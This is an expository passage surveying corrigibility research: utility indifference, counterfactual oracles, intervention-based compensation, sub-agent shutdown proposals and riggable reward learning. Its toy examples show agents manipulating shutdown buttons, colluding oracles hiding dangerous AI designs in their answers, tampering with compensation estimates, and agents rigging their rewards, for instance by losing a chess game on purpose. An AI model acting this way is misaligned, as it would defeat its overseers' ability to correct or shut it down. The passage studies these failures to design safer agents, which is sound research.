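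This is still a narrower fault than the infinite improbability drive. An agent with the 2015 formula can distort the odds of any lottery it can connect to its button. Under the 2010 scheme, the agent keeps accurate odds for lotteries, coins and asteroids, and misjudges only the signal and whatever depends on it. The scheme also does not solve the building-site problem, because an agent that plans for a failed signal has no reason to make sure that its machines will obey a successful one.

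### Disbelief and constant rewards

An agent can act as if an event won't happen without believing anything false about it. Armstrong calls this "effective disbelief". *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates it with two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails. The other knows that the coin is fair, but receives a fixed reward if it lands heads, whatever else happens. Both will bet on tails at any odds. The second gambler does so because losing the bet doesn't change the reward.

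They prove that the two attitudes always lead to the same behavior if the event is unriggable, which means that no policy can change its probability. Let Z be the event, z its probability, R the agent's ordinary reward and π a policy. An agent that thinks Z is impossible removes the cases where Z occurs and rescales the rest:

V_disbelief(π) = ( Σ P(w; π) × R(w), over every w in which Z does not occur ) / (1 − z)

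An agent with accurate beliefs that receives a constant c whenever Z occurs values the policy at

V_constant(π) = c × z + Σ P(w; π) × R(w), over every w in which Z does not occur

The sum is the same in both lines, so

V_constant(π) = c × z + (1 − z) × V_disbelief(π)

Since Z is unriggable, z is the same number for every policy. The second agent's values are therefore the first agent's values multiplied by a fixed positive number, with another fixed number added. Neither operation changes which policy comes out best, and the size of c doesn't matter. (The proof needs z to be less than 1. If Z is certain, the first agent divides by zero and the second is indifferent to everything.)

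If a policy can change z, the two agents' preferences can differ. Let Z be a press of the shutdown button in the original coin example. An agent that disbelieves in presses builds the arm. An agent that gets a constant reward for a press has no preference if that reward is 0, but prefers building the arm by 15.5 to 6.5 if it is 20.

The theorem doesn't imply that either agent is safe from the exploit. The random device presses the button half the time, and if the agent rewires it to press only on tails, the probability of a press stays the same. An agent that believes the button will never be pressed would rewire the device, and so would an agent that gets a constant reward when the button is pressed. To block the exploit, the event must be one that the agent cannot couple to anything, as with the exogenous fault.

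Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example is a concert robot that gives wristbands to people it takes to be over 18 and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's looks indicate the right age group two times in three. The robot earns 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one. It also loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any wrong wristband and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for each correction. The robot gives everyone a wristband because this earns it 0.99 per visitor, while judging visitors by their looks would earn it about 0.50.

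The remedy is to give the robot a reward of 0 whenever the human doesn't check, which makes it act as if the human always does. When the human checks, an extra wristband doesn't increase drink sales, because the human will remove it. For a visitor who looks too young, handing out a wristband leads to a fine two times in three, and withholding one leads to a fine one time in three. The robot therefore goes back to deciding by how old visitors look, even though the human checks only 1% of them.

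A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post had already suggested doing the same thing through beliefs, by giving worlds with an explosion a prior probability of zero. Armstrong agreed it would have the same effect but preferred to adjust utilities. An AI with a false prior might work out that people had tampered with it, and would sometimes see an event it considered impossible.

An agent with a constant reward can observe Z and update normally, but it then has no reason to prefer one action over another. This is a reason to use Armstrong's compensation term for shutdown instead of a constant reward. The term fixes the agent's average utility after a successful signal but preserves the differences in utility between its options, so the agent still has a reason to shut down properly.

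Effective disbelief can also persist after an observation that should end it. Suppose somebody sends a 100-digit binary code down a noisy wire to switch on a second machine. Very rarely, noise replaces the code with 100 random digits. The agent's reward is constant unless this happens, so the agent can affect its reward only in that case. It expects the code to arrive but plans as if it won't, because random digits have only a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching the code. When the code does arrive, the agent can still affect its reward only if noise happened to produce the same digits. It then plans for a world in which the second machine is on, but acts as if this coincidence had occurred.

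### Oracles that earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer

The same reasoning gives a design for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can still influence the world through its answers. If it earns a reward for accuracy, it may prefer a self-fulfilling prediction, or a message that persuades someone to release it. In the 2010 discussion, Armstrong suggested making an oracle indifferent to its readers by passing its answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them.

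Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop this into a "counterfactual oracle". After the oracle answers, a random event E occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then scores the erased answer against what actually happens. If the answer is not erased, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. Because its reward is constant whenever people read its answer, the oracle acts as if no one will read it.

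Suppose the oracle is asked to predict a quantity F, such as a share price. If it answers o, a suitable score is −(F − o)². The expected score is highest when o equals the expectation of F. Only erased answers earn a score, so the best answer is E[F | E], the expectation of F given that the answer is erased. An erased answer can't affect F, so the oracle can't use its answer to make F easier to predict. The design's safety depends on this and on an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate.

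Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased predictions, which nobody read. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions that people read did not. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction.

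An oracle rewarded for accuracy when its answer is read would do better to say 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy so that its reward doesn't depend on how readers react. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that someone who has read an answer knows it wasn't erased, so the answer describes the wrong situation whenever the outcome depends on what readers believe.

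Heitzig prefers answers that remain true once people have read them, but a question may have several. A startup might fail if an oracle gives it a 10% chance of success and flourish if the oracle gives it 90%. Either forecast would be right, so an oracle that picks one determines the company's prospects. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves it no discretion. The set always includes the forecast for the case in which the oracle declines to answer, which is close to what a counterfactual oracle would report. This answers the objection that the forecast describes the wrong world, but the reader gets a range instead of a single number.

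Erasure also has practical drawbacks. Somebody must be able to score an unread answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment even after an erasure. Rare erasures also slow the oracle's learning. In the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worries that an oracle with little feedback might produce a harmful message by chance while exploring, and that a long run of zero rewards could train it incorrectly. Another suggests skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer. The participants also point out that the oracle's objective must cover only the current question. If it also includes the scores of the oracle's successors, the oracle has an incentive to influence its readers.

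*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so its users never lose a real answer.

### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after one oracle's answer is erased, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expects someone to do so, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's possibly manipulative answer.

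*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two oracles could exploit this gap. Each hides a design for a dangerous AI in the last digits of its answer. If people read the design and build it, the new AI arranges the highest possible reward for the *other* oracle. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. Whenever the first oracle is eligible for a reward, there is a 99% chance that people have read the second one's answer, so each can greatly increase the other's reward while giving up almost nothing.

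Neither oracle's message improves its own score, so an oracle that considers only the effects of its answer has no reason to start such a trade. The trade requires oracles that reason "superrationally", each treating its own choice as settling what a similar reasoner will choose. The post adds that even these oracles would not automatically cooperate, because cooperation depends on their incentives and on the precautions around them.

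But an oracle that reasons causally can still end up giving a dangerous design. Suppose the second oracle is committed to sending its design. The AI that people build from it could then steer events so that the first oracle's most accurate answer contains a dangerous design too. The first oracle would give that answer simply because it was accurate. A commenter on the post describes a version without bargaining, in which one oracle predicts share prices and the other crop yields. Each correctly predicts a world where a hostile AI has taken control because of the other's numbers, and its own numbers encode the same AI.

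The commenter proposes a different counterfactual, in which each oracle assumes that its *algorithm* returns a blank answer wherever anything runs or simulates it, not just that its own answer goes unread. A second oracle that modeled the first would see only the blank and have nobody to coordinate with. Nobody has shown how to build this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly finds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others they don't know how to implement.

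A simpler precaution is to use a single random event to erase every oracle's answer together. An oracle would then earn a reward only when people had read none of the answers, so the other oracles could not help it. Oracles with separate owners would need a shared source of randomness, and the vulnerability would return if even one owner did not take part.

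## Replacing the condition with a counterfactual

Armstrong's 2010 scheme needs a source of randomness that the agent cannot reach. Other repairs avoid this requirement by keeping the shutdown button as the event and changing how the compensation is calculated. After a press, they credit the agent with what it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button or if pressing it had done nothing, rather than with its average result over the cases in which nobody presses it.

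### Compensation for each observation

So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, presented the work of Soares and colleagues to an online forum. (So8res is Soares's username, and FAI stands for "friendly AI".) A commenter called Karl replied with a change to the compensation term. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus

h(a, o) = max U_N(a, o, b) − max U_S(a, o, b)

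where each maximum is over the final actions b that are open to the agent. The first part is the most normal utility the agent could still get, given everything it has observed, if it carried on working despite the press. The second part is the most it can get from U_S.

As before, the compensation is a constant by the time the agent picks its final action, so the agent still shuts down properly after a press, with a total of max U_N(a, o, b). If nobody presses the button, it maximises U_N and receives the same expression. Its first action therefore maximises

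E[U; a] = Σ p(o ; a) × max U_N(a, o, b), over every o in O

This sum includes every observation, weighted by its true probability. It is not conditioned on the button, so there is no P(C) to divide by. The agent plans as if it will keep pursuing U_N even after the button is pressed.

In the coin-and-arm example, where a shutdown is worth 2, the two rules differ only when the coin lands tails and the button goes down:

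| After building the arm | Probability | Total utility, 2015 rule | Total utility, Karl's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up, heads | 0.45 | 10 | 10 |
| Down, heads | 0.05 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Down, tails | 0.50 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Score | | 10 | 5 |

Watching the coin also scores 5, so the agent has no reason to build the arm. The lottery plan fails too, because the agent's credit after a loss is only the 99 it would have had anyway.

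The repair works even if the agent never sees the coin, provided the calculation treats the press as evidence of how the coin landed. Once the agent has built the arm, a press implies a 10/11 probability that the coin landed tails. The expected normal utility after a press is therefore about 0.91, and the score is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0.91, which is 5 again.

Karl's rule doesn't solve the building-site problem, because U_S still cancels out. Another commenter, lackofcheese, tried to fix this by adding U_S to the objective. The first attempt had the agent maximise

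E[U_N | not pressed; a] + E[U_S | pressed; a]

Karl pointed out that this lets the agent gain by managing the news in two ways: causing a press after news that is bad for U_N, and preventing one after news that is bad for U_S. Suppose a shutdown is worth 4 on tails and 0 on heads. If the agent watches the coin, it scores 5 + 2 = 7. If it builds the arm, the coin has landed heads whenever the button is unpressed and mostly tails when it is pressed, so the agent scores 10 + 3.6 = 13.6.

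The second attempt applies Karl's idea to both utility functions. Whatever the agent observes, it receives a fixed mixture of the two best results still open to it:

(1 − k) × max U_N(a, o, b) + k × max U_S(a, o, b)

The agent plans as if it will have to shut down with a fixed probability k, whether or not anyone presses the button. Once the button is actually pressed or left unpressed, the agent acts on the appropriate utility function. Karl's rule is the limit as k shrinks to zero. In the last example, both watching and building the arm now score 5(1 − k) + 2k. On the building site, making the machines obedient lowers normal utility by 0.01 units and avoids a loss of 1,000 at shutdown, so the agent does it if k is more than about 1 in 100,000.

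It is hard to decide how much weight, k, to give U_S. So8res noted that choosing k means choosing a scale for comparing U_S with U_N, and nothing in the problem fixes that scale. Lackofcheese gave the example of an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it, and builds an army of sub-agents. The stakes under U_N are so high that the AI may accept the shutdown penalty for building sub-agents without a working button. A larger weight on U_S would prevent that but would also dominate the AI's small everyday decisions. Lackofcheese suggested writing U_S so that larger failures are penalized more, but nobody knows how to write such a function.

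### Compensation under an intervention

So8res welcomed the idea and restated it using interventions. In this version the agent's utility is

U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed); a] if the button stays up

U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed); a] if the button goes down

The expectations come from the agent's model of the world after its first action and before its observation, with the button's state overwritten. An agent that acts many times needs a separate correction for each partial history. So8res thought the formula met all the requirements of the 2015 paper, but expected it to have some undesirable property because the team had been slow to notice the problem with the first version.

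The coin and the arm illustrate one such property. Overwriting the button leaves the coin fair, so E[U_N | do(not pressed); a] is 5 with or without the arm. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays up only on heads, and the agent receives 10 units of normal utility with probability 0.45 and a credit of 5 with probability 0.55. This comes to 7.25, compared with 5 for watching. The U_S terms add 2 in both cases. The agent still gains from building the arm because it receives the average utility when the toss is bad.

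Where the button has no effect of its own on U_N, the general result is the earlier covariance formula without the division by P(C). With C the event that the button stays up, the normal-utility part of the score is

E[U_N] + Cov(U_N, C)

This rule therefore doesn't magnify unlikely events. In the lottery, the covariance adds only about 0.1, which gives the ticket a score of about 99.2, so the agent keeps its 100. The rule stops the infinite improbability drive but not the milder exploit with the coin.

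One way to remove the remainder is to keep the actual observation when calculating the compensation. The observation is split into the button's state and everything else, including the coin. The calculation then follows the three-step counterfactual from the barometer example: update on everything else, overwrite the button's state, and compute the expected normal utility. If the coin lands tails and the button is pressed, the agent receives a credit of 0, and building the arm scores 5. Lackofcheese's proposal had required the comparison to use "the same" observation, a detail the shorter formula omits.

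The other way is to apply the intervention to the whole objective, so that the agent maximises E[U_N | do(not pressed); a]. The intervention deletes the arrow from the arm to the button, so the arm can no longer link the button to the coin, and both actions score 5. However, this objective includes only U_N, so it needs another mechanism to make the agent shut down and give it a reason to prepare for shutdown.

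### Factoring out the button

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah worked on a more general problem, in which an agent maximises some quantity while ignoring any effect it has through one channel. If the channel is the button, the agent should get no credit for what it achieves by changing the button's state. Armstrong describes a simpler variant in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. An ordinary agent values an action a at

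Σ P(b | a) × E[u | b, a], over both button states b

Armstrong's variant replaces P(b | a) with a fixed P(b) that doesn't depend on the action:

Σ P(b) × E[u | b, a], over both button states b

This is the fixed weighting from Arbital's asteroid example, and the agent can exploit it in the same way, by choosing which outcomes go with which state.

Take an AI with a button that changes its goal from paperclips to staples. The AI receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each amount equally likely, and sees how many it has. It may then press the button, and it turns each unit into one object of whichever kind it now wants. Its objective gives each goal a fixed weight of one half. If presses have nothing to do with the number of units, the average is 5.5 under both goals and the score is 5.5. If the AI presses the button only when it has 10 units, it averages 10 staples with the button pressed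 and 5 paperclips otherwise:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

The AI still makes 5.5 objects on average, but it plans as if it received 10 units half the time instead of one time in ten. The gain comes from the difference between these two probabilities. Sorting the draws gains nothing when each state's real probability equals its weight. For example, if the AI presses whenever it has 6 units or more, each state occurs half the time, and the score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5.

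Under an intervention, even pressing only at 10 gains nothing. Setting the button to "staples" from outside carries no information about the number of units, so the average is 5.5 under each goal. The repaired objective is therefore

Σ P(b) × E[u | do(b), a], over both button states b

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the same problem three years later, using a lottery ticket and a press after a loss. With a fixed weight of 0.9 on the unpressed button and the utilities from the earlier lottery, the plan scores about 900,000. (The commenter thought that both button states would then contain mostly great outcomes. In fact the pressed state contains the losing tickets, but the unpressed state is enough to make the plan attractive.)

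An intervention doesn't specify where P(b) comes from, so Armstrong's variant needs a background policy to generate it. Another commenter objected that if this policy acted at random, for example, people might never press the button. The AI would then be confident of never seeing a press, whatever it was really doing, and wouldn't look at the button. Armstrong suggested updating P(b) at each step, so that the AI would account fully for its past actions and ignore only the effect of the action it was considering. It would then start watching the button once it had done something alarming. The commenter replied that because such an AI plans using the current P(b), it might prefer to rewrite itself into an AI that keeps this distribution permanently.

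Taylor and Olah instead take the distribution from the AI's own policy. The AI compares alternatives while holding the button's behavior fixed, and a policy is optimal only if no alternative beats it given the button behavior that the policy itself produces. This can leave the AI with expectations that never come true. Suppose an AI picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and always copies it, and the AI scores 1 if the numbers differ and 0 otherwise. If the AI treats the opponent's choice as fixed, it can't settle on 0, because it would then rather pick 1, and it can't settle on 1 for the same reason. The only stable policy is to choose each number half the time. The AI then expects an average score of 0.5, but it always scores 0 because the opponent copies whichever number it picks.

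Interventions also make an agent ignore useful warnings. Suppose somebody will press the button exactly when a fair coin lands heads. The agent sees the coin, then must make either a paperclip, worth 6 if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 4 if it is not. Following the coin would earn 5 on average. But an agent that intervenes on the button, with a weight of one half on each state, treats the coin as irrelevant. It calculates that following the coin is worth 2.5 and always making a paperclip is worth 3, so it always makes a paperclip and earns only 3 on average. Such an agent will not start to wind down its work when it sees its programmers walking toward the off-switch, although that is often the best time to do so.

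### Bribes that depend on the button

In the 2014 discussion, Armstrong found a way to exploit the do-based formula. Suppose that somebody is certain to press the button and that the agent's normal utility is otherwise 0. A briber offers a deal in which the agent gives up 1 unit of normal utility now and receives 2 units if the button reads "not pressed". Since the button will be pressed, the deal is really worth −1. But the agent calculates its compensation as if the button were not pressed, so it values the deal at −1 + 2 = 1. It accepts, and would keep accepting such deals until it had nothing left to give up.

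Karl's repair and the 2010 scheme are open to similar offers. In the 2010 scheme, the businessperson could profit from the agent's confidence that the signal would fail. Under Karl's repair, a briber can promise the agent 2 units if it is still working after the press. Karl's formula credits the agent with the best it could have done under U_N, including the option of carrying on to collect the payment, even though the agent actually shuts down and collects nothing.

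Whether a bribe works depends on which variable the intervention changes. If it changes the physical button, everything the button normally affects changes too, so anyone who can see the button can base a promise on it.

So8res considered intervening on an internal reading instead. The observation is split into P, which records "press" or "not press", and R, which contains all the other evidence, including the sight of people pressing the button. The intervention overwrites only P, so the agent can consider a world in which people pressed the button but P records that they didn't. The agent then rejects a bribe of 2 units "if the humans don't press the button", because in its calculation the humans do press it and the deal is worth −1. But it still accepts a bribe of 2 units "if P records 'not press'". This bribe is harder to offer, since few people can inspect an agent's internal variables,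 but So8res conceded that the agent could still be exploited.

So8res suggested that the agent treat P as having no effects. Under that assumption, no briber can respond to P, so overwriting P brings no payment. The objection is that P does have effects. P is meant to make the agent shut down, and other people can see whether it has. So8res thought the assumption would be very hard to set up and called it "horribly hacky".

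Armstrong noticed that such a bribe makes sense only because of how the agent calculates. An agent could therefore refuse any deal that exists only because of some property of its algorithm. Armstrong thought this rule too rigid and wondered about a probabilistic version. An honest customer might also choose an agent because of how it makes decisions, so the rule would need a way to tell customers from bribers.

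### Corrupting the estimate

Each of these repairs also requires someone or something to calculate the compensation. If the programmers choose the amount when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them for more. If a program calculates it, the agent may have a reason to tamper with the program.

Suppose the agent expects 10 from running and 2 from shutting down, so the correct compensation is 8. If it can make the program report that running was worth 1,000, the compensation rises to 998 and a press becomes worth 1,000. The agent now wants somebody to press the button. Conditioning on the actual observation doesn't prevent this, because the agent has changed the value assigned to the cases without changing which cases count.

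Tampering with the program helps the agent if the agent's utility depends on whatever the program outputs at the time of the press. If the utility function instead contains a fixed calculation, altering the machine that performs it achieves nothing. But no real calculation of this kind can be exact, and an agent can exploit its errors without tampering with anything.

So8res gave a version of this problem with two agents. The second agent has the same utility function as the first, including the first agent's expectations, but knows where those expectations are wrong. Suppose the first agent expected a mine to yield 10 units, and the second knows the mine is empty. The second agent gets nothing from the mine if it runs, but if somebody presses the button, it is compensated for the 10 units the first agent expected. So8res called this dependence on one agent's expectations brittle, and lackofcheese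 asked whether an agent with limited computing power might make the same kind of systematic errors about itself.

### Two sub-agents with opposite assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell take a different approach in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. Instead of combining U_N and U_S in one utility function with correction terms, they give each to a separate sub-agent inside the AI. The first maximises

E[U_N | do(not pressed), observations]

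and the second maximises

E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]

The AI acts twice, and the button's state is settled in between. Both sub-agents must agree on each action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action. The sub-agents can negotiate and make binding contracts.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the sub-agents will begin by betting on the button. The first sub-agent is certain that the button will stay up, so it expects to lose nothing by promising to hand over control if the button is pressed. The second is certain that the button will be pressed, so it promises to hand over control if the button stays up. Once the button's state is known, the AI therefore acts entirely on the utility function that matches that state.

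Second, the AI's first action must be at least as good as the default under both utility functions. Unlike Karl's rule, this gives the AI a reason to prepare for shutdown. On the building site, the second sub-agent would veto machines that ignore the shutdown button, because it is sure that this flaw will matter.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their third claim, that the AI won't manipulate the button. In both sub-agents' models, nothing in the world affects the button's state, so neither expects to gain by trying to change it. But Wentworth and Lorell worry that bets with outsiders, who have ordinary beliefs about the button, might still create an incentive to manipulate it.

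A commenter tested the third claim with a lottery that the AI has no choice about entering. In a simplified version there are three equally likely situations:

| Situation | U_N | U_S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| The AI controls the button | 6 | −6 |

Under ordinary conditioning, if the AI presses the button in the third situation, the first sub-agent gets 0 and the second gets −3. If the AI leaves the button alone, they get 3 and 0. Both prefer the second plan, so they would agree to control the button together. The reply was that the calculation should use an intervention instead of ordinary conditioning. Under an intervention, the first sub-agent averages U_N over all three situations and gets 2 whichever plan the AI follows, and the second gets −2. The commenter accepted this. Replacing do(pressed) with ordinary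 conditioning would bring the exploit back, though two sub-agents would have to agree on it, whereas before a single agent could plan it.

The commenter then raised a different worry, that the AI might lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could interfere with the reading or press the button. Both sub-agents have strong preferences that depend on the button's state, and both think the button sets itself. They therefore care about reading it accurately but not about whether people can reach it, and people might cut the wires or block the camera. A reply to a similar comment argued that the AI would manipulate the signal only to make it more accurate. This addresses the worry about false readings, but the AI could still lock the button away.

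Wentworth and Lorell list several shortcomings of their proposal. The AI has no particular incentive to keep the button working or the operators alive. The two sub-agents and the operators have to agree on what counts as a press, and keep agreeing as the sub-agents learn more. Either sub-agent might hack its way out of the arrangement instead of negotiating. Someone also has to decide how much bargaining power each sub-agent gets.

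"Do nothing" may be the best action under U_S, which makes it a problematic default even though it seems the safest choice. If the second sub-agent can't do better than doing nothing, it will veto every other action, and the AI will never do any work.

Another commenter described an investment that costs 1 unit at the first step and returns 10 at every later one. The second sub-agent is sure of a shutdown at the second step, so it expects the cost but none of the returns and may veto the investment. The reply was that U_S need not count that cost, since it is a separate utility function. This is fair, but it makes the proposal depend more on how U_S is designed.

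Both sub-agents also falsely believe that people's attempts to press the button don't affect whether it goes down, so an outsider who knows better can win money from them. One suggested fix was to add a third sub-agent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about profiting from the others' bets, which would correct the AI's overall odds. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this sub-agent would again give the AI a reason to influence the button. A later comment in the discussion traced the use of interventions back to So8res's 2014 formula. That formula put both expectations into one utility function, while the sub-agents have to bargain to combine them.

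### A claimed solution to switching goals

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the original problem is still open. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints an account by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and colleagues did their work. The account describes workshops at which mathematicians looked for an AI that would let people switch it from one utility function to another, and reports that "nobody came up with a really good idea".

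One commenter on that post replied that a solution already exists. The commenter had thought of an idea, then found that it closely resembled Armstrong's utility indifference combined with a known change that prevents managing the news. The commenter thought this fully solves "the narrow problem" of switching an AI's goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch.

In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob are in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter. If anyone presses its button, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his reward so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when the button is pressed, he gets an extra £10. This adjustment is feasible because Bob's contract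 can state the rule in advance and an actuary can calculate the payment afterwards.

The device accounts for the traffic when somebody presses the button, the same change Karl made in 2014. Suppose Bob has two hours left, and the walk to the bridge takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 60 in heavy traffic. He expects £100 if traffic is light and £60 if it is heavy. Under the 2015 rule, he could arrange for a press whenever traffic was heavy and be credited with £100 every time. Under the commenter's rule, a press in heavy traffic leaves him with £60, so he gains nothing by arranging one.

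This is a correct answer to the coin and the arm, but it may not solve the problem MIRI described. The commenter points out that Bob won't give up one second to take a route that passes near both places, because he loses nothing if somebody redirects him. This is the building-site problem again. MIRI's version also requires an AI that keeps the switching mechanism in its own code and installs the same button in any robots it builds. Bob is indifferent to his receiver, and he would do better to leave it behind if it slowed him down at all.

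The rule also assumes that the device's estimates are right and that Bob can't affect them. If the estimate included payments that others had promised to make at Tower Bridge, Bob would pay £1 for a promise of £2 there, even if he knew Alice was about to redirect him.

MIRI writes that "shutdown" was perhaps an unfortunate name for the problem. The aim was to understand how an AI could update its preferences on one more yes-or-no answer from people without removing the machinery that does so, manipulating the answer, or predicting the final result and ignoring any later corrections. If the estimate is honest, a payment rule like Bob's deals with the incentive to manipulate the answer, but it gives the AI no reason to preserve the machinery.

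Much of the surrounding discussion is instead about whether the toy model deserves so much attention. Several commenters argue that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that humans, companies and language models often don't behave that way. One defender of the model asked for an alternative design that was highly intelligent, had goals people could switch with a button, and avoided all the known failures. Another commenter offered Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences, meaning agents that, for some pairs of options, neither prefer one nor regard the two as exactly equal. That commenter added that such an agent needs a rule for choosing between those options, and that only some rules leave it willing to be shut down.

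## Rewards tied to an event of fixed probability

Utility indifference ties two utility functions to one event: U_N applies if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Designers can tie rewards to other events in the same way. Let X be any event, R_1 the reward that counts if X happens, and R_2 the reward that counts if it doesn't. With 1_X equal to 1 when X happens and 0 otherwise, the agent maximises

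E[1_X × R_1 + (1 − 1_X) × R_2]

This average covers every case, so calculating it doesn't require dividing by the probability of X. The agent can still gain by influencing X, sometimes without changing X's probability.

### Rigging: the wristband robot

An event is riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. For an event to be unriggable, the agent must be unable to influence its probability at any stage, not just at the start.

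Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This rigs the event X that a visitor has a wristband.

If the robot judges visitors by their looks, half of them end up with wristbands. It earns 1/2 per visitor at the bar and loses 1/300 in fines, netting 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, the chance that a visitor ends up with one rises from 1/2 to 199/200, because only the under-18s whom the human checks, about 1 visitor in 200, end up without one. The robot then earns 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 per visitor.

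Tying rewards only to unriggable events rules out the wristband reward, but an agent can still exploit some rewards that meet this condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke require it for what they call a compound reward, a sum of the kind above.

### An event that always has probability one half

Suppose a fair coin determines which of two tasks is easy. R_1 is 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and R_2 is the reverse. Before the toss, the agent either chooses which face of the coin will trigger X or ties X to a second, unrelated coin.

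| What triggers X | P(X) | Average reward on heads | Average reward on tails | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unrelated coin | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If heads triggers X, R_1 and R_2 each count exactly when they are easy to earn. The agent then collects a reward of 10 every time, even though it has not improved at either task and the coin is still fair.

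X is unriggable here because its probability is 1/2 before the toss under every policy, and the agent can't change whether X happens after the toss. (If the agent could choose the trigger after seeing the coin, it could make X certain or impossible, so X would be riggable.) But X is influenceable, meaning that the agent can affect whether it happens in a particular case. On any given toss, choosing heads as the trigger instead of tails changes whether X happens.

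The average reward splits into three terms:

P(X) × E[R_1] + (1 − P(X)) × E[R_2] + Cov(1_X, R_1 − R_2)

Fixing P(X) fixes the weights on the first two terms, which sum to 5 in this example, but it doesn't fix the covariance, which is 0 with an unrelated coin and 5 when heads triggers X. The incentive disappears only if X is independent of the chance events that make one reward easier than the other, and stays independent whatever the agent does. Without a division by P(X), this agent can't do what the lottery agent did and make a one-in-ten-million event count as a near certainty, but it can still double its score.

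*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent defeats its designers' purpose by changing which reward goes with which result of a coin toss. The coin assigns the agent its side in a game of chess. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still counts half the time, so the choice of reward is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

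In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that being unriggable is like a drug having no average effect in a medical trial, while being uninfluenceable is like the drug having no effect on any individual. A drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half equally may have an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

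### Learning which reward is correct

The chess agent knows the rule that will select its reward, but Armstrong and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that learn their reward from people while acting on what they have learned so far. They define a learning process broadly, as any rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate rewards given the agent's full history of actions and observations.

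Their running example is a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the matter. Being a banker pays 10 and being a doctor pays 1. The same rule falls into three different classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | None | Uninfluenceable |
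| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Can change the answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward, or the probability of each reward, depends only on facts about the environment, so that the child's questions only reveal those facts. With separate coin tosses, no such facts exist. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the facts would have to make banker certainly correct for the mother's answer to settle the matter, and doctor certainly correct for the father's answer to settle it, and they cannot do both.

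*Learning and manipulating learning* connects unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the rule of ordinary reasoning that the belief you expect to hold, on average, after seeing some evidence must equal your belief now. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin, and the face showing determines an agent's reward. If the agent looks at the coin, it will become certain of the face, but it is equally likely to find heads or tails. If it turns the coin to heads, it will also become certain, but it knows in advance that the face will be heads. The agent's probabilities resemble a learner's in both cases, but only looking at the coin conserves expected evidence.

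A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. If the child asks the mother, it gets 9 under the banker reward and 0 under the doctor reward. If it asks the father, it gets 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes the banker reward count, and 9 is more than the 1 it would get under the doctor reward by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards leads the best policy to make one.

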